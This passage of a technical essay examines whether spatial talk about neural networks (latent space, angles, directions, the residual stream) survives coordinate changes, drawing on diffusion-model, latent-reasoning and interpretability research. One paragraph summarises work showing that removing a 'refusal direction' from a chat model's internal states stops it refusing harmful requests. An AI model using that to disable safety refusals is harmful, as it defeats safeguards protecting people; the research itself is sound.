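A point between the text vectors for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse produced a picture of a room's interior. The rating of the compressed picture's relevance is puzzling. Schaerf defines a candidate as relevant if changing it changes the final picture, and changing the compressed picture should do that, because the decoder computes the final picture from it. All the ratings are based on a few sample pictures, made by adding noise or the values for "A dog" to each candidate.

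The internal layers of the noise-predicting network are the other candidate. In many diffusion models this network is a U-Net, which has an encoder, a bottleneck and a decoder. Skip connections copy the encoder's results straight to the decoder, so the bottleneck doesn't determine the whole output. The network also produces a separate set of internal states at every step. The bottleneck is also large, typically holding 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers in Stable Diffusion. That is 160 times as many as a typical StyleGAN code and five times as many as a compressed picture of 64 × 64 × 4 numbers.

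Schaerf therefore tested the layers one at a time. The program generated an original picture and an edited one in parallel, and at every step it replaced the original's internal state at the chosen layer with the edit's. No single replacement turned the original into the edit. Different layers affected the picture's structure, its content, and its colours and surface details. Schaerf concludes that GANs achieve synthesis "in a strict sense", with one layer's state determining the output, while diffusion models achieve it only "in a broad sense", through many layers together.

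The important layers were late in the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early decoder of Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder of Kandinsky. Schaerf takes this variation as a problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on similar internal representations. But two models could represent the same inputs in similar ways at different depths, so the finding counts only against a version of the hypothesis that also predicts where in the network the representations occur.

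### How much the examples can support

The essay refers readers to a companion paper, *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025), for the full method and results. In it, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, whose U-Net has twelve skip connections. They generated picture A and saved the values on these connections at every step. They then generated picture B from the same starting noise, but replaced the values on some of the connections with those saved from A.

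Replacing the values of the bottleneck or the three connections nearest to it had almost no visible effect. Replacing the next three connections produced a coherent blend. In one example, the result had an elephant's outline and a savannah from A, with B's colours and zebra stripes. Further out, replacing one group of connections produced random distortions, and replacing the outermost group produced something like two overlaid photographs. The connections used in the first 500 of the 1,000 steps determined the foreground's content, and those used in the last 500 determined the background.

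Schaerf and colleagues tested the resulting editing method on a standard set of style-transfer tasks. Replacing one connection scored 28.55 for matching the requested style, the highest of the eleven entries, though the next best scored 28.38. Replacing two connections preserved the original picture better, with a perceptual difference of 0.57 instead of 0.67 (lower is better), but the style score fell to 26.27. Two rival methods preserved more, at 0.47 and 0.51. So the connections are useful for editing, but these scores do not measure how much of a picture each layer determines. The evidence on that is the example pictures, and Schaerf and colleagues acknowledge that "content" and "style" have no precise definition.

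If replacing the bottleneck's values leaves even one picture nearly unchanged, the bottleneck doesn't always determine the output. But a few examples are weak support for the claim that almost all diffusion models divide the work into structure, content and surface. Earlier researchers, working mostly with models trained on narrow sets such as faces, found that replacing the bottleneck's values did change a picture's high-level content. The companion paper also doesn't cover Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky or Flux. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, criticise humanities scholars for judging a probabilistic system by a single output, a criticism that also applies here. A stronger test would replace each layer across hundreds of picture pairs and score the changes in shape and colour automatically.

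### Whether latent space is a folk theory

Offert and Dhaliwal also use the term "folk theory" for an account of AI that seems to work in practice but is disconnected from how the systems operate. They mean the accounts of critics who treat a model as a black box and theorise from its inputs and outputs. Schaerf extends this criticism to accounts of latent space, arguing that media theorists based theirs on GANs and kept them after the technology changed.

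Berry, for example, writes in *Vector Theory* that in a GAN or a diffusion model one can pass smoothly from a photograph of a dog to one of a cat, by way of a "dat" or a "cog", and that latent space has "no empty spaces, only unvisited coordinates". Schaerf's room interior shows that one can't assume every such route works, though it doesn't show that the route from dog to cat fails.

Berry also describes unmade pictures as "already present" in latent space, which draws on the everyday meaning of "latent" as hidden and waiting to appear. In plainer terms, the decoder will compute some picture from any code. A calculator will multiply any two numbers, but few people would say the answers were already waiting in it. The scholar Kate Crawford, who also answered Kuo and Lee's questionnaire, objected to giving a "quasi-religious role to this space of statistical banality".

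One could reply that the formal sense of "latent space" still applies. Every candidate in the table above takes values in a vector space, and Schaerf's experiment depends on this because the program can substitute one state for another only if both are lists of the same form. The companion paper states that diffusion models lack a single latent space but also discusses "the latent spaces of Stable Diffusion", which is consistent if the plural means the possible values of several layers. The folk theory is the assumption that such a layer must also be dense, smooth, organised and relevant.

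Even the formal sense doesn't need the word "space". The 2024 essay offers a "code view" as an alternative to its "space view". In the code view, a latent space is just the values of the neurons in the bottleneck. Each of the four properties can also be stated this way. Smoothness, for example, means that small changes to the values make small changes to the picture.

### Reasoning in latent space

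Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Normally, the program computes a final vector for the current token, uses it to choose the next word, and looks up that word's vector as the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, a method that leaves out the word for a fixed number of steps and feeds the final vector straight back in:

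$$\text{with words: } x_{t+1} = e(w_t) \qquad\qquad \text{without: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the final vector at step $t$, $w_t$ is the word the program chooses from it, $e$ looks up that word's vector, and $x_{t+1}$ is the next input. "Latent" now means roughly "not written out", and the method neither involves a bottleneck nor assumes that nearby vectors mean similar things. The vector fed back as input, $h_t$, has the same number of components as a word vector, so both belong to the same vector space. But *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) points out that the model's weights were fitted to word vectors, which follow a different pattern, so the two may not be interchangeable.

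Coconut's developers suggested that a vector can keep several possible next steps open where a word would commit to one, so the model could explore many lines of reasoning at once. They found signs of this in puzzles about chains of categories, where the vectors' readouts favoured several candidate steps and then narrowed to the right one. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a comparison model that received the same fixed vectors for every question instead of the fed-back ones. This model showed the same pattern and solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

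They then removed the extra steps from Coconut. Its accuracy on the puzzles hardly changed, going from 98.0% to 97.8%, but its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. Feeding the final vector back in before answering therefore helps this model with arithmetic and makes almost no difference to its category puzzles. Saying that Coconut reasons in latent space about arithmetic but not about categories would support the same predictions, but it would also suggest a search through a space, which results from the comparison model had already put in doubt.

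However, a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors carry information about the problem. *CALR* (2026) describes a related system whose accuracy fell from 43% to 1% without its vectors, but stayed at 42% with vectors from a different problem. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found that a chess model made legal moves just as often when a fixed vector or random noise replaced the fed-back ones. Removing the vectors made its play only slightly worse, and its play collapsed only when exact zeros replaced them. The chess result comes from one model in one independent study, but in both systems the specific content of the vectors had little effect on performance.

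The evidence that the content matters is better for Coconut's arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem but replaced its internal states with those from another. Doing this at all the fed-back positions moved the output strongly towards the other problem's answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, took readouts from the vectors. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. At successive points in the run, the tokens with the highest readouts included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer. Across the arithmetic models they tested, they could recover a full set of expected steps in 65% to 93% of the correct answers.

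## Distance, angle and direction

Researchers often compare two internal states by asking how far apart they are or whether they point the same way. They usually compare directions with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To compute it, they multiply the vectors number by number, add the products to get the dot product, and divide by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and the distance between two vectors is the length of their difference.

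Nobody has to imagine an arrow to use these formulas, so "angle" and "distance" easily pass the restatement test. The invariance test is harder to pass, because the formulas depend on the particular numbers the network happens to hold.

### Three states, written three ways

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and three inputs give it the states A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 1). The next layer computes one weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights 1 and 2. A programmer can rewrite this network without changing that sum. One way is to multiply the first number of every state by 10 and divide its weight by 10. Another is to add the second number of every state to the first and subtract the first weight from the second.

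| | As first written | First number × 10 | Second number added to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (10, 1) | (2, 1) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Readout weights | (1, 2) | (0.1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Readouts for A, B, C | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Cosine of A and B | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| Cosine of B and C | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Cosine of A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

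All three versions give the same outputs. But B starts out equally similar to A and C, becomes almost parallel to A when the first number grows, and is more similar to C in the last version. The right angle between A and C disappears too. Distances also change. B is 1 away from both A and C at first, but 10 away from C after the multiplication. So "B is more like A than like C" isn't a fact about what this network computes.

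The general rule uses any matrix $D$ that some other matrix, $D^{-1}$, can undo. If $h$ is the state and $W$ holds the weights of the next layer, then

$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh.$$

Every readout keeps its value, because its weights change along with the state. The rewriting also preserves linear dependence, so B is the sum of A and C in every version above. It preserves subspaces too, which are the sets of all weighted sums of some given vectors. If every state for questions about geography is a weighted sum of the same three vectors, then after the rewriting every such state is a weighted sum of the same three new vectors.

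If the next layer also adds a constant, a programmer can add one fixed vector to every state and adjust that constant to cancel the vector's effect. Adding (5, 5) turns A into (6, 5) and C into (5, 6), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.98. B is then no longer the sum of A and C, but the difference between any two states stays the same.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about a network's representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes count as mere rewriting. Allowing more kinds of rewriting leaves fewer geometric statements true of the network. If one allows multiplication by any invertible matrix and addition of any constant vector, points on a line stay on a line and subspaces keep their dimension, but angles can change. If one allows only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, angles stay the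 same too. If one also excludes scaling, lengths and distances stay the same as well.

### The effect in trained networks

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how much cosines can change in two small trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. ("Gauge freedom" is a physics term for a choice of description that has no observable effect.) Cain multiplied the states of the last hidden layer by a matrix and the final weights by its inverse. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two states changed by an average of 0.13 in the digit network and 0.05 in the photograph network.

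Cain also listed each state's ten nearest neighbours by cosine, before and after the change. The overlap, meaning the number of states on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72 in each network. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 states, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, not the roughly 28% that Cain infers. A stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, gave 37% of the states in the photograph network a different nearest neighbour. Since Cain chose the matrices, these figures show how much cosines can change, but not that an ordinary measurement on either network is wrong.

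One could object that Cain's rewritten networks have an extra step, because the program computes the old state and then multiplies it by the matrix. The earlier layer could avoid this step only by producing the new state directly, which a nonlinearity usually prevents. With ReLU, however, the earlier layer can include the multiplication by 10 by using weights ten times as large, because 10 × ReLU(*p*) equals ReLU(10*p*).

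Adding the second number to the first doesn't work. If *p* and *q* are the two sums before the nonlinearity, the new first number should be ReLU(*p*) + ReLU(*q*), but the earlier layer can compute only the ReLU of a single weighted sum of *p* and *q* plus a constant. For (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both results should be 1, so the constant must be 1. But then (0, 0) also gives 1 instead of 0. Other nonlinearities allow even less. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) cites Héctor Sussmann's 1992 proof that in a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant parts, the weights can absorb only a reordering of the hidden numbers and flips of their signs.

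Researchers disagree about whether the extra step matters. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, count every reversible matrix as a rewriting, because the later computation can begin by undoing it, leaving every output unchanged. Yao and colleagues count only changes that a network's own weights can absorb. Their rule seems better for the invariance test. If any reversible extra step counted, so would the swap of 2s and 8s in the toy autoencoder, and then even linear dependence would fail the test. Hu and colleagues avoid this by considering only changes that preserve linear structure, but that assumes linear structure is what matters.

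### The dispute over cosine similarity

Older methods for making word vectors, such as word2vec and GloVe, apply no nonlinearity to the vectors. They fit one table of vectors for words and another for the contexts in which the words occur. The fit depends only on the products of the two tables, so it stays the same if the word vectors are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that people then test the word vectors with cosines, which stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. By the paper's formula, there are 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines of 300-number vectors without changing the fit. One set of word vectors may therefore score higher than another on a word-similarity test only because training happened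 to reach a different one of many equally good solutions.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Training also includes a penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, one can rescale each position in the vectors separately without changing the recommendations. In an extreme case, where each vector has as many numbers as there are items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each table separately, one can only rotate or reflect the vectors, which doesn't change the cosines.

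Steck and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Even moderate choices of scale greatly changed which items appeared alike. They expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems, though they tested only linear models.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, the numbers can't be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change the lengths. Setting the lengths to 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected the angles. Many current embedding models, including CLIP, set their vectors to length 1 before computing the training error.

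The argument is right for most sets of vectors, but the proof has a gap. For example, multiplying the first number in each of the four vectors (±0.71, ±0.71) by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (±0.87, ±0.5). All four still have length 1, but the cosine between the two vectors with a positive first number rises from 0 to 0.5. A varied enough set of vectors rules this out, and a trained model with thousands of items would normally have such a set.

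Even so, a unique cosine is not necessarily a good measure of how similar two meanings are. Steck and colleagues leave open whether it is one with their second kind of penalty. CLIP's cosines are well defined, but in Boisnard's comparison they still placed Kosuth's dark photographs of neon among the brightest artworks.

### What a transformer's weights allow

Transformers normalise their vectors too, though for a different reason, which is to keep the numbers at a manageable size. Most current language models use RMSNorm. It divides each number in a vector by the vector's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned gain:

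$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\,\frac{h_i}{\sqrt{(h_1^2 + \dots + h_d^2)/d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $g_i$ is the gain for the $i$-th entry. A transformer applies this step to a copy of the running sum before each attention layer and each MLP.

RMSNorm rules out the multiplication by 10. It would divide B = (1, 1) by 1 but (10, 1) by about 7.1, while it would divide C by 0.71 in both cases. No fixed change to the later weights can compensate, because the multiplication changes the divisor for B but not for C. Rotations and reflections preserve a vector's length and therefore its root mean square. RMSNorm's gains still interfere with rotations, but one can absorb the gains into the next matrix by multiplying each column by the corresponding gain. The weights can then absorb any rotation.

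*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the vectors in real language models to make them easier to store with only 4 bits per number. Storing them this way is hard because a few numbers in a transformer's vectors are often far larger than the rest. The rotation leaves no single number very large, and *QuaRot* changes the weights to match, so in exact arithmetic the output stays the same. After rounding to 4 bits, the largest LLaMA-2 model kept 99% of its score on a set of standard tasks.

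For the vectors that a transformer passes between layers, then, angles survive every linear rewriting that the weights can absorb. Lengths don't quite survive. If one doubles the token vectors and everything that the layers add to them, RMSNorm divides the doubling away again, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This result doesn't carry over to other vectors in the same model:

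| Vectors | Linear changes that the weights can absorb | Do angles survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum, with RMSNorm | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling | Yes |
| Queries and keys, without rotary position encoding | Any reversible matrix on the queries, with a matching one on the keys | No |
| Values | Any reversible matrix, undone by the matrix after attention | No |
| MLP numbers after a ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying single numbers by positive amounts | No |

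The row on queries and keys repeats the example of A, B and C, with the three states as keys and the readout weights (1, 2) as the query. Attention uses only the dot products of queries and keys, so, as Yao and colleagues show, the angle between two keys is not a property of what the model computes. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position. This leaves fewer ways to change the vectors without changing the computation, but some of those still change the angles. Tsugrii's claim that angle carries over from two dimensions to 768 is mathematically correct, but whether an angle reflects what the network computes or only the coordinates used to describe it depends on which vectors someone measures.

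### Whether a single number has an identity

Researchers sometimes report that one particular number in a state, say the 17th, matters for some behaviour. A rotation spreads the 17th number over all the others, so after QuaRot there may be no such number to report. But absorbing the gains changes how the model is stored, so Sweeney asks what is possible if the gains stay where they are. With gains of 2 and 3, a rotation by 45 degrees would mix the two numbers, and the gain step would then need a full matrix instead of two separate gains, which the model's file has no place for. If the gains differ enough across the model, the only rotations and reflections left are signed permutations, which reorder the numbers and flip some of their signs. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models and found no pair of numbers whose gains matched throughout a model.

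LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, allows even fewer changes because it also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers. One can still reorder the numbers or flip all their signs together, but flipping only some signs would change the average. When Sweeney flipped signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the readouts for the next token changed by as much as 106, compared with about 0.0001 at most for signed permutations in the models with RMSNorm.

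Sweeney then showed the effect of ignoring the signs, using an adapter, a small set of additions to a model's weights that adapts it to one task. The task here was telling positive film reviews from negative ones. With the adapter, the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 classified 94.5% of reviews correctly. Sweeney randomly reordered the numbers in the model's vectors, flipped random signs and adjusted the weights so that the model still computed the same thing. Without the adapter, the rewritten model classified 52.5% correctly.

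| How Sweeney moved the adapter to the rewritten model | Reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Copied it unchanged | 62.2% |
| Reordered its entries but ignored the sign flips | 52.3% |
| Reordered its entries and flipped the signs | 94.4% |

In four language models, a standard method for finding the ten most influential numbers picked ten different positions after the same rewriting. When Sweeney translated these positions back, all ten matched the originals. So a report that "the 17th number matters" is useful only if readers know which version of the network it describes.

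Ordinary training doesn't scramble numbers this way. In the pairs that Sweeney compared, at least 96% of the numbers kept their positions when a company trained a finished model further. But two models trained separately are not rewritings of each other. For the 1.5-billion-weight versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, using the best reordering to predict one model's states from the other's was less accurate than guessing the average. A rotation explained about 15% of the variation on new text, and a less restricted linear map explained 47%. The invariance test therefore concerns different descriptions of one network, and passing it is no evidence that a second network has the same geometry.

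### Why a few numbers are so large

Tim Dettmers reported that a few positions in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. If rotations make no difference to what a transformer computes, one would instead expect training to spread each feature over many positions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause of these large values. They call a basis, or choice of coordinates, privileged if something in the model or its training makes the individual coordinates special.

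The model had 200 million weights and represented each token as a vector of 1,280 numbers. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 positions held an extreme value at some point in a large sample of text. Kurtosis is a statistic that is 3 for bell-shaped data and higher when extreme values are common. If features had no preferred positions, the numbers in a typical vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, and rotating the vectors at random reduced it to almost exactly 3.

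They then ruled out two possible causes, LayerNorm and rounding. LayerNorm treats individual coordinates specially, but a model trained instead with a single-gain version of RMSNorm still produced the extreme values. Rounding could favour keeping large and small values in separate positions, but rotating the finished model barely changed its error, and models trained with random rotations built in did as well as the original.

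In one model with a built-in rotation, every layer undid the same rotation before computing and reapplied it afterwards. The vectors passed between layers then had no extreme positions, but extreme positions reappeared in the coordinates the layers used for computing. In another model, each layer had its own rotation, and the effect nearly vanished. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers establish the special positions together. The remaining cause they suspected was Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights during training. Adam scales the adjustment to each weight by the recent history of that weight alone, so its results depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. They consider this explanation provisional, since there could be another cause.

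Later work on training supports the general idea. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, built an algorithm that rotates its coordinates during training, and report that it trains language models 1.3 to 1.35 times as efficiently as AdamW, a common form of Adam. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect which network training produces, even if it makes no difference to the finished network's output. The large values are real and have causes, and engineers have to deal with them. But they are specific to one stored version of the network, and rotation can remove them without changing any prediction.

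### Concepts as directions

Much interpretability research relies on the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it as the idea that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in their internal states. The evidence it cites includes a simple probe by Marks and Tegmark that separates true statements from false ones across many topics.

Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that the same change to a state always adds a given concept, so that states with and without it differ by a constant vector. Another is that some readout detects the concept. A third is that each state is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They also discuss concepts that need several dimensions, such as the days of the week. None of these three claims requires an angle or a length.

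*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Park and colleagues' definition of when a vector represents an attribute that is either present or absent. Roughly, it does so if adding a positive multiple of the vector to the state makes the attribute more probable in the output without changing the probabilities of unrelated attributes. "Direction" here means only that any positive multiple will do. The definition can therefore be restated without spatial words, and it holds in every coordinate system if the vector changes along with the state. The survey also describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

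Researchers run into trouble when they treat a readout and an added vector as the same direction, because whether the two match depends on how the state's numbers are scaled and is not a fact about the network. Suppose the readout with weights (1, 2) detects a concept, and adding (1, 2) to a state produces it. One might report a single direction that does both. If a programmer then multiplies the first number of every state by 10, the readout's weights become (0.1, 2) and the vector to add becomes (10, 2). Both work as before, but the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.24.

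How angles are defined affects experiments as well as descriptions. Arditi and colleagues studied why chat models refuse harmful requests, using the difference between a model's average states for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this vector made models refuse, and removing its direction from the states stopped them from refusing. Yao and colleagues note that the two operations rely on different mathematical assumptions. Adding a vector has the same effect in any coordinates, but removing a direction means subtracting the multiple of the vector that leaves the rest of the state at right angles to it, so the result depends on what counts as a right angle.

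The difference can be large. Removing the direction of B from C in the original numbers leaves (−0.5, 0.5), with a readout of 0.5. With the first number multiplied by 10, the same procedure leaves about (−0.10, 0.99), with a readout of 1.97. In the running sum of a transformer with RMSNorm, every allowed change preserves right angles, so the procedure has a single result. A researcher who applied the procedure to keys or values would be running a different experiment in each set of coordinates.

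### Choosing an inner product

One response is to keep angles but stop assuming that the dot product is the right way to compute them. The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines lengths and angles. Researchers have proposed several others, and three of them use essentially the same formula:

$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top S\,v, \qquad S = \left(x_1x_1^\top + \dots + x_nx_n^\top\right)^{-1}$$

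The vectors $x_1$ to $x_n$ are some reference collection. If a change of coordinates multiplies $u$, $v$ and these vectors by $D$, the effects cancel and the angle stays the same. With A, B and C as the reference collection, the cosine is 0.5 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, and −0.5 for A and C in all three versions of the network.

The proposals differ in what they choose as the reference:

- Cain suggests the network's own states on a set of inputs. Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening, a change of coordinates after which the states vary equally in every direction.
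- Park and colleagues use the vectors from which a language model computes its readouts for the tokens, after subtracting their average. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to come out at right angles.
- Hu and colleagues use "atoms", a long list of vectors such that each state is, as nearly as possible, a weighted sum of a few of them. They find the atoms by training a separate network.

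Each removes the dependence on coordinates but adds a dependence on the data. If the input that produces A occurs twice in the data, the cosine of A and B falls from 0.5 to 0.41 and that of B and C rises to 0.67, even though the network hasn't changed.

Park and colleagues' "causal inner product" has the most direct link to a model's output. The readout for a token $y$ is the dot product of the final state $\lambda$ with that token's vector $\gamma(y)$. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* shows that one may subtract a fixed vector $\gamma_0$ from every token's vector, multiply the result by a reversible matrix $A$, and multiply the state by the matching inverse:

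$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top A\,(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0) = \lambda^\top\gamma(y) - \lambda^\top\gamma_0$$

The last term is the same for every token, so it shifts all the readouts equally and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues choose the matrix so that the ordinary dot product agrees with their inner product. In these coordinates, a concept's probe and the vector that adds the concept can be the same list of numbers, which is why the survey says the inner product unifies probing and steering. But the choice rests on the assumption that independent concepts should be at right angles. And because RMSNorm has only one gain per coordinate, a standard transformer couldn't absorb most such matrices into its weights without an extra step.

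Hu and colleagues also begin with right angles. They define an inner product under which atoms are at right angles to one another and equally long, and derive the formula from that. A real list has more atoms than a state has numbers, so the atoms can't all be at right angles, and the method measures how nearly they are. Across 40 combinations of data, model and training method, atoms that scored better also had clearer and more consistent meanings according to human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.71. However, the combinations differ in much besides their angles, so the correlation is weak evidence for this inner product over another.

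### An angle that no later layer uses

Even an angle that passes the invariance test may have no effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose a state has three numbers and the third has a weight of zero in every later layer. The states (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions, and rotating both together doesn't change the angle between them. They have the same length, so RMSNorm divides them by the same amount, and every later layer computes the same results from both.

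Two states that point in nearly the same direction can also produce very different outputs. The states (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a readout with weights (0, 1000) gives 10 for one and −10 for the other. To find out whether a difference between two states matters, a researcher has to look at the weights that use it, or change one state into the other and see whether the output changes.

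## The residual stream

The running sum that a transformer keeps for each token has a name of its own. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2021 framework for transformer circuits, call it the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$h_L = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + \dots + f_L(h_{L-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, $h_L$ is its state after layer $L$, and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ computes from the state it receives. Attention and the MLP count as separate layers, and attention also uses the states of earlier tokens. The definition contains no spatial words, so a researcher who uses "residual stream" in this sense speaks as literally as a physicist who mentions a field of force.

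Other researchers often call these vectors embeddings. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" partly because it emphasises that each layer adds to what it received. They also think "embedding" misleads people into expecting a vector about the token at that position, when much of the vector often concerns other tokens. In Mahajne and Moldwin's small transformer, for example, the last plus sign's vector ends up including a near copy of the value vector for 6, and that copy determines the answer.

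The word "residual" also causes confusion. A residual is normally what remains after a subtraction. This fits a layer's output, which equals the new state minus the old one, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out. In the usual diagrams, a line bypassing each layer carries the whole input forward, and the layer adds an adjustment to it. But McCormick writes in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of tutorials on transformers, that he long thought the line meant a small residue of the input was mixed back into the output.

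McCormick now pictures an assembly line on which each layer makes a small tweak, but the equation doesn't require the tweaks to be small. In the two-number network from the first section, the second layer added (−1, 1) to (1, 1), a change as long as the state itself.

### The images and their algebra

Elhage and colleagues use several more metaphors for the sum. Each can be restated in algebra, and their paper gives most of the equations. Below, $W_I$ is a layer's first matrix, $W_O$ is its last, and $z$ is the list of numbers that the layer multiplies by $W_O$.

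| Image | Algebra |
|---|---|
| The stream is a communication channel between layers. | An earlier layer's output is a term in the state that a later layer receives. |
| A layer reads from the stream. | It computes $W_I h$, a list of weighted sums of the state. |
| A layer writes to the stream. | It replaces $h$ with $h + W_O z$. |
| The stream is a memory. | A term in the sum after one layer is also a term after every later layer. |
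| A layer deletes information. | It adds the negative of an earlier term. |
| The stream has limited bandwidth. | The state has $d$ numbers. |
| Attention moves information from token $j$ to token $i$. | The state of token $i$ gains the term $A_{ij} W_O W_V h_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the share that attention gives to token $j$ and $W_V$ is the value matrix. |

So all of these images pass the restatement test. Elhage and colleagues also use the equations to calculate how much one layer affects another, through what they call virtual weights.

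Suppose an early layer adds $W_O z$ to the state, and a much later layer begins by multiplying the state by $W_I$. Since $W_O z$ is one term of the state, the later layer's result includes the term

$$W_I (W_O z) = (W_I W_O)\, z$$

The product $W_I W_O$ is a single matrix that connects the two layers as if they were adjacent. Its weights are called "virtual" because the model's file holds only the two separate matrices.

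In the two-number network, the first layer adds ReLU(*a*) times (0, 1), and the second layer computes *a* + *b* − 1, so its input weights are (1, 1). The virtual weight between them is 1×0 + 1×1 = 1, which means that the first layer's result raises the second layer's sum by the same amount. One can treat the final readout for "yes", with weights (−1, 1), in the same way. For the run that began at (1, 0), this divides the readout into three contributions:

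| Term in the sum | Vector | Contribution to the "yes" readout |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 0) | −1 |
| First layer's output | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second layer's output | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| Final state | (0, 2) | 2 |

Virtual weights stay the same under more changes of coordinates than angles do. Rewriting every state with an invertible matrix $D$ turns $W_O$ into $DW_O$ and $W_I$ into $W_I D^{-1}$, so the product $W_I W_O$ is unchanged. A statement about which layers read what other layers wrote can therefore be a fact about the computation, regardless of the coordinates chosen for the residual stream.

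The same method explains the spatial-sounding "direct path" that Elhage and colleagues describe, on which a token's embedding flows down the stream to the output without going through any layer. In algebra, the readouts include the term $W_U W_E\,t$, where $t$ picks out the current token, $W_E$ is the embedding table and $W_U$ computes the readouts. This term depends on no other token, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

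Normalisation complicates this slightly, though Elhage and colleagues set it aside as a scaling that varies from input to input. For any one input, RMSNorm divides every term by the same number before a layer uses the state, so the contributions keep their proportions. But that number depends on the whole sum, so changing one term rescales the others.

### What the images lead readers to expect

At each layer, the program computes a new list of numbers from the old one and can then overwrite the old one. Nothing travels between layers the way the same water moves down a stream. The metaphor is right about order, since later layers can use what earlier layers added and never the reverse.

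The stream metaphor is less helpful for tracing a piece of information through the network's states, because each state is only a total. McCormick calculates that with an input of 8,192 tokens, attention in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produces about eight million vectors that can enter the final sum, which has 4,096 numbers. Many different sets of contributions would give the same total, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart has to record the contributions as the program computes them.

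Elhage and colleagues also write that information, once added, "persists in a subspace unless another layer actively deletes it." This is true if it means that a term stays in the sum, but the term stays there even after deletion. In the run above, the second layer added −1 to the first number, which cancelled the 1 from the starting vector, and both terms are still in the equation. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons in trained models regularly cancel information this way. These neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so a neuron that responds to a large readout adds a vector that reduces that readout. Elhage and colleagues caution that such neurons may do this only in certain cases.

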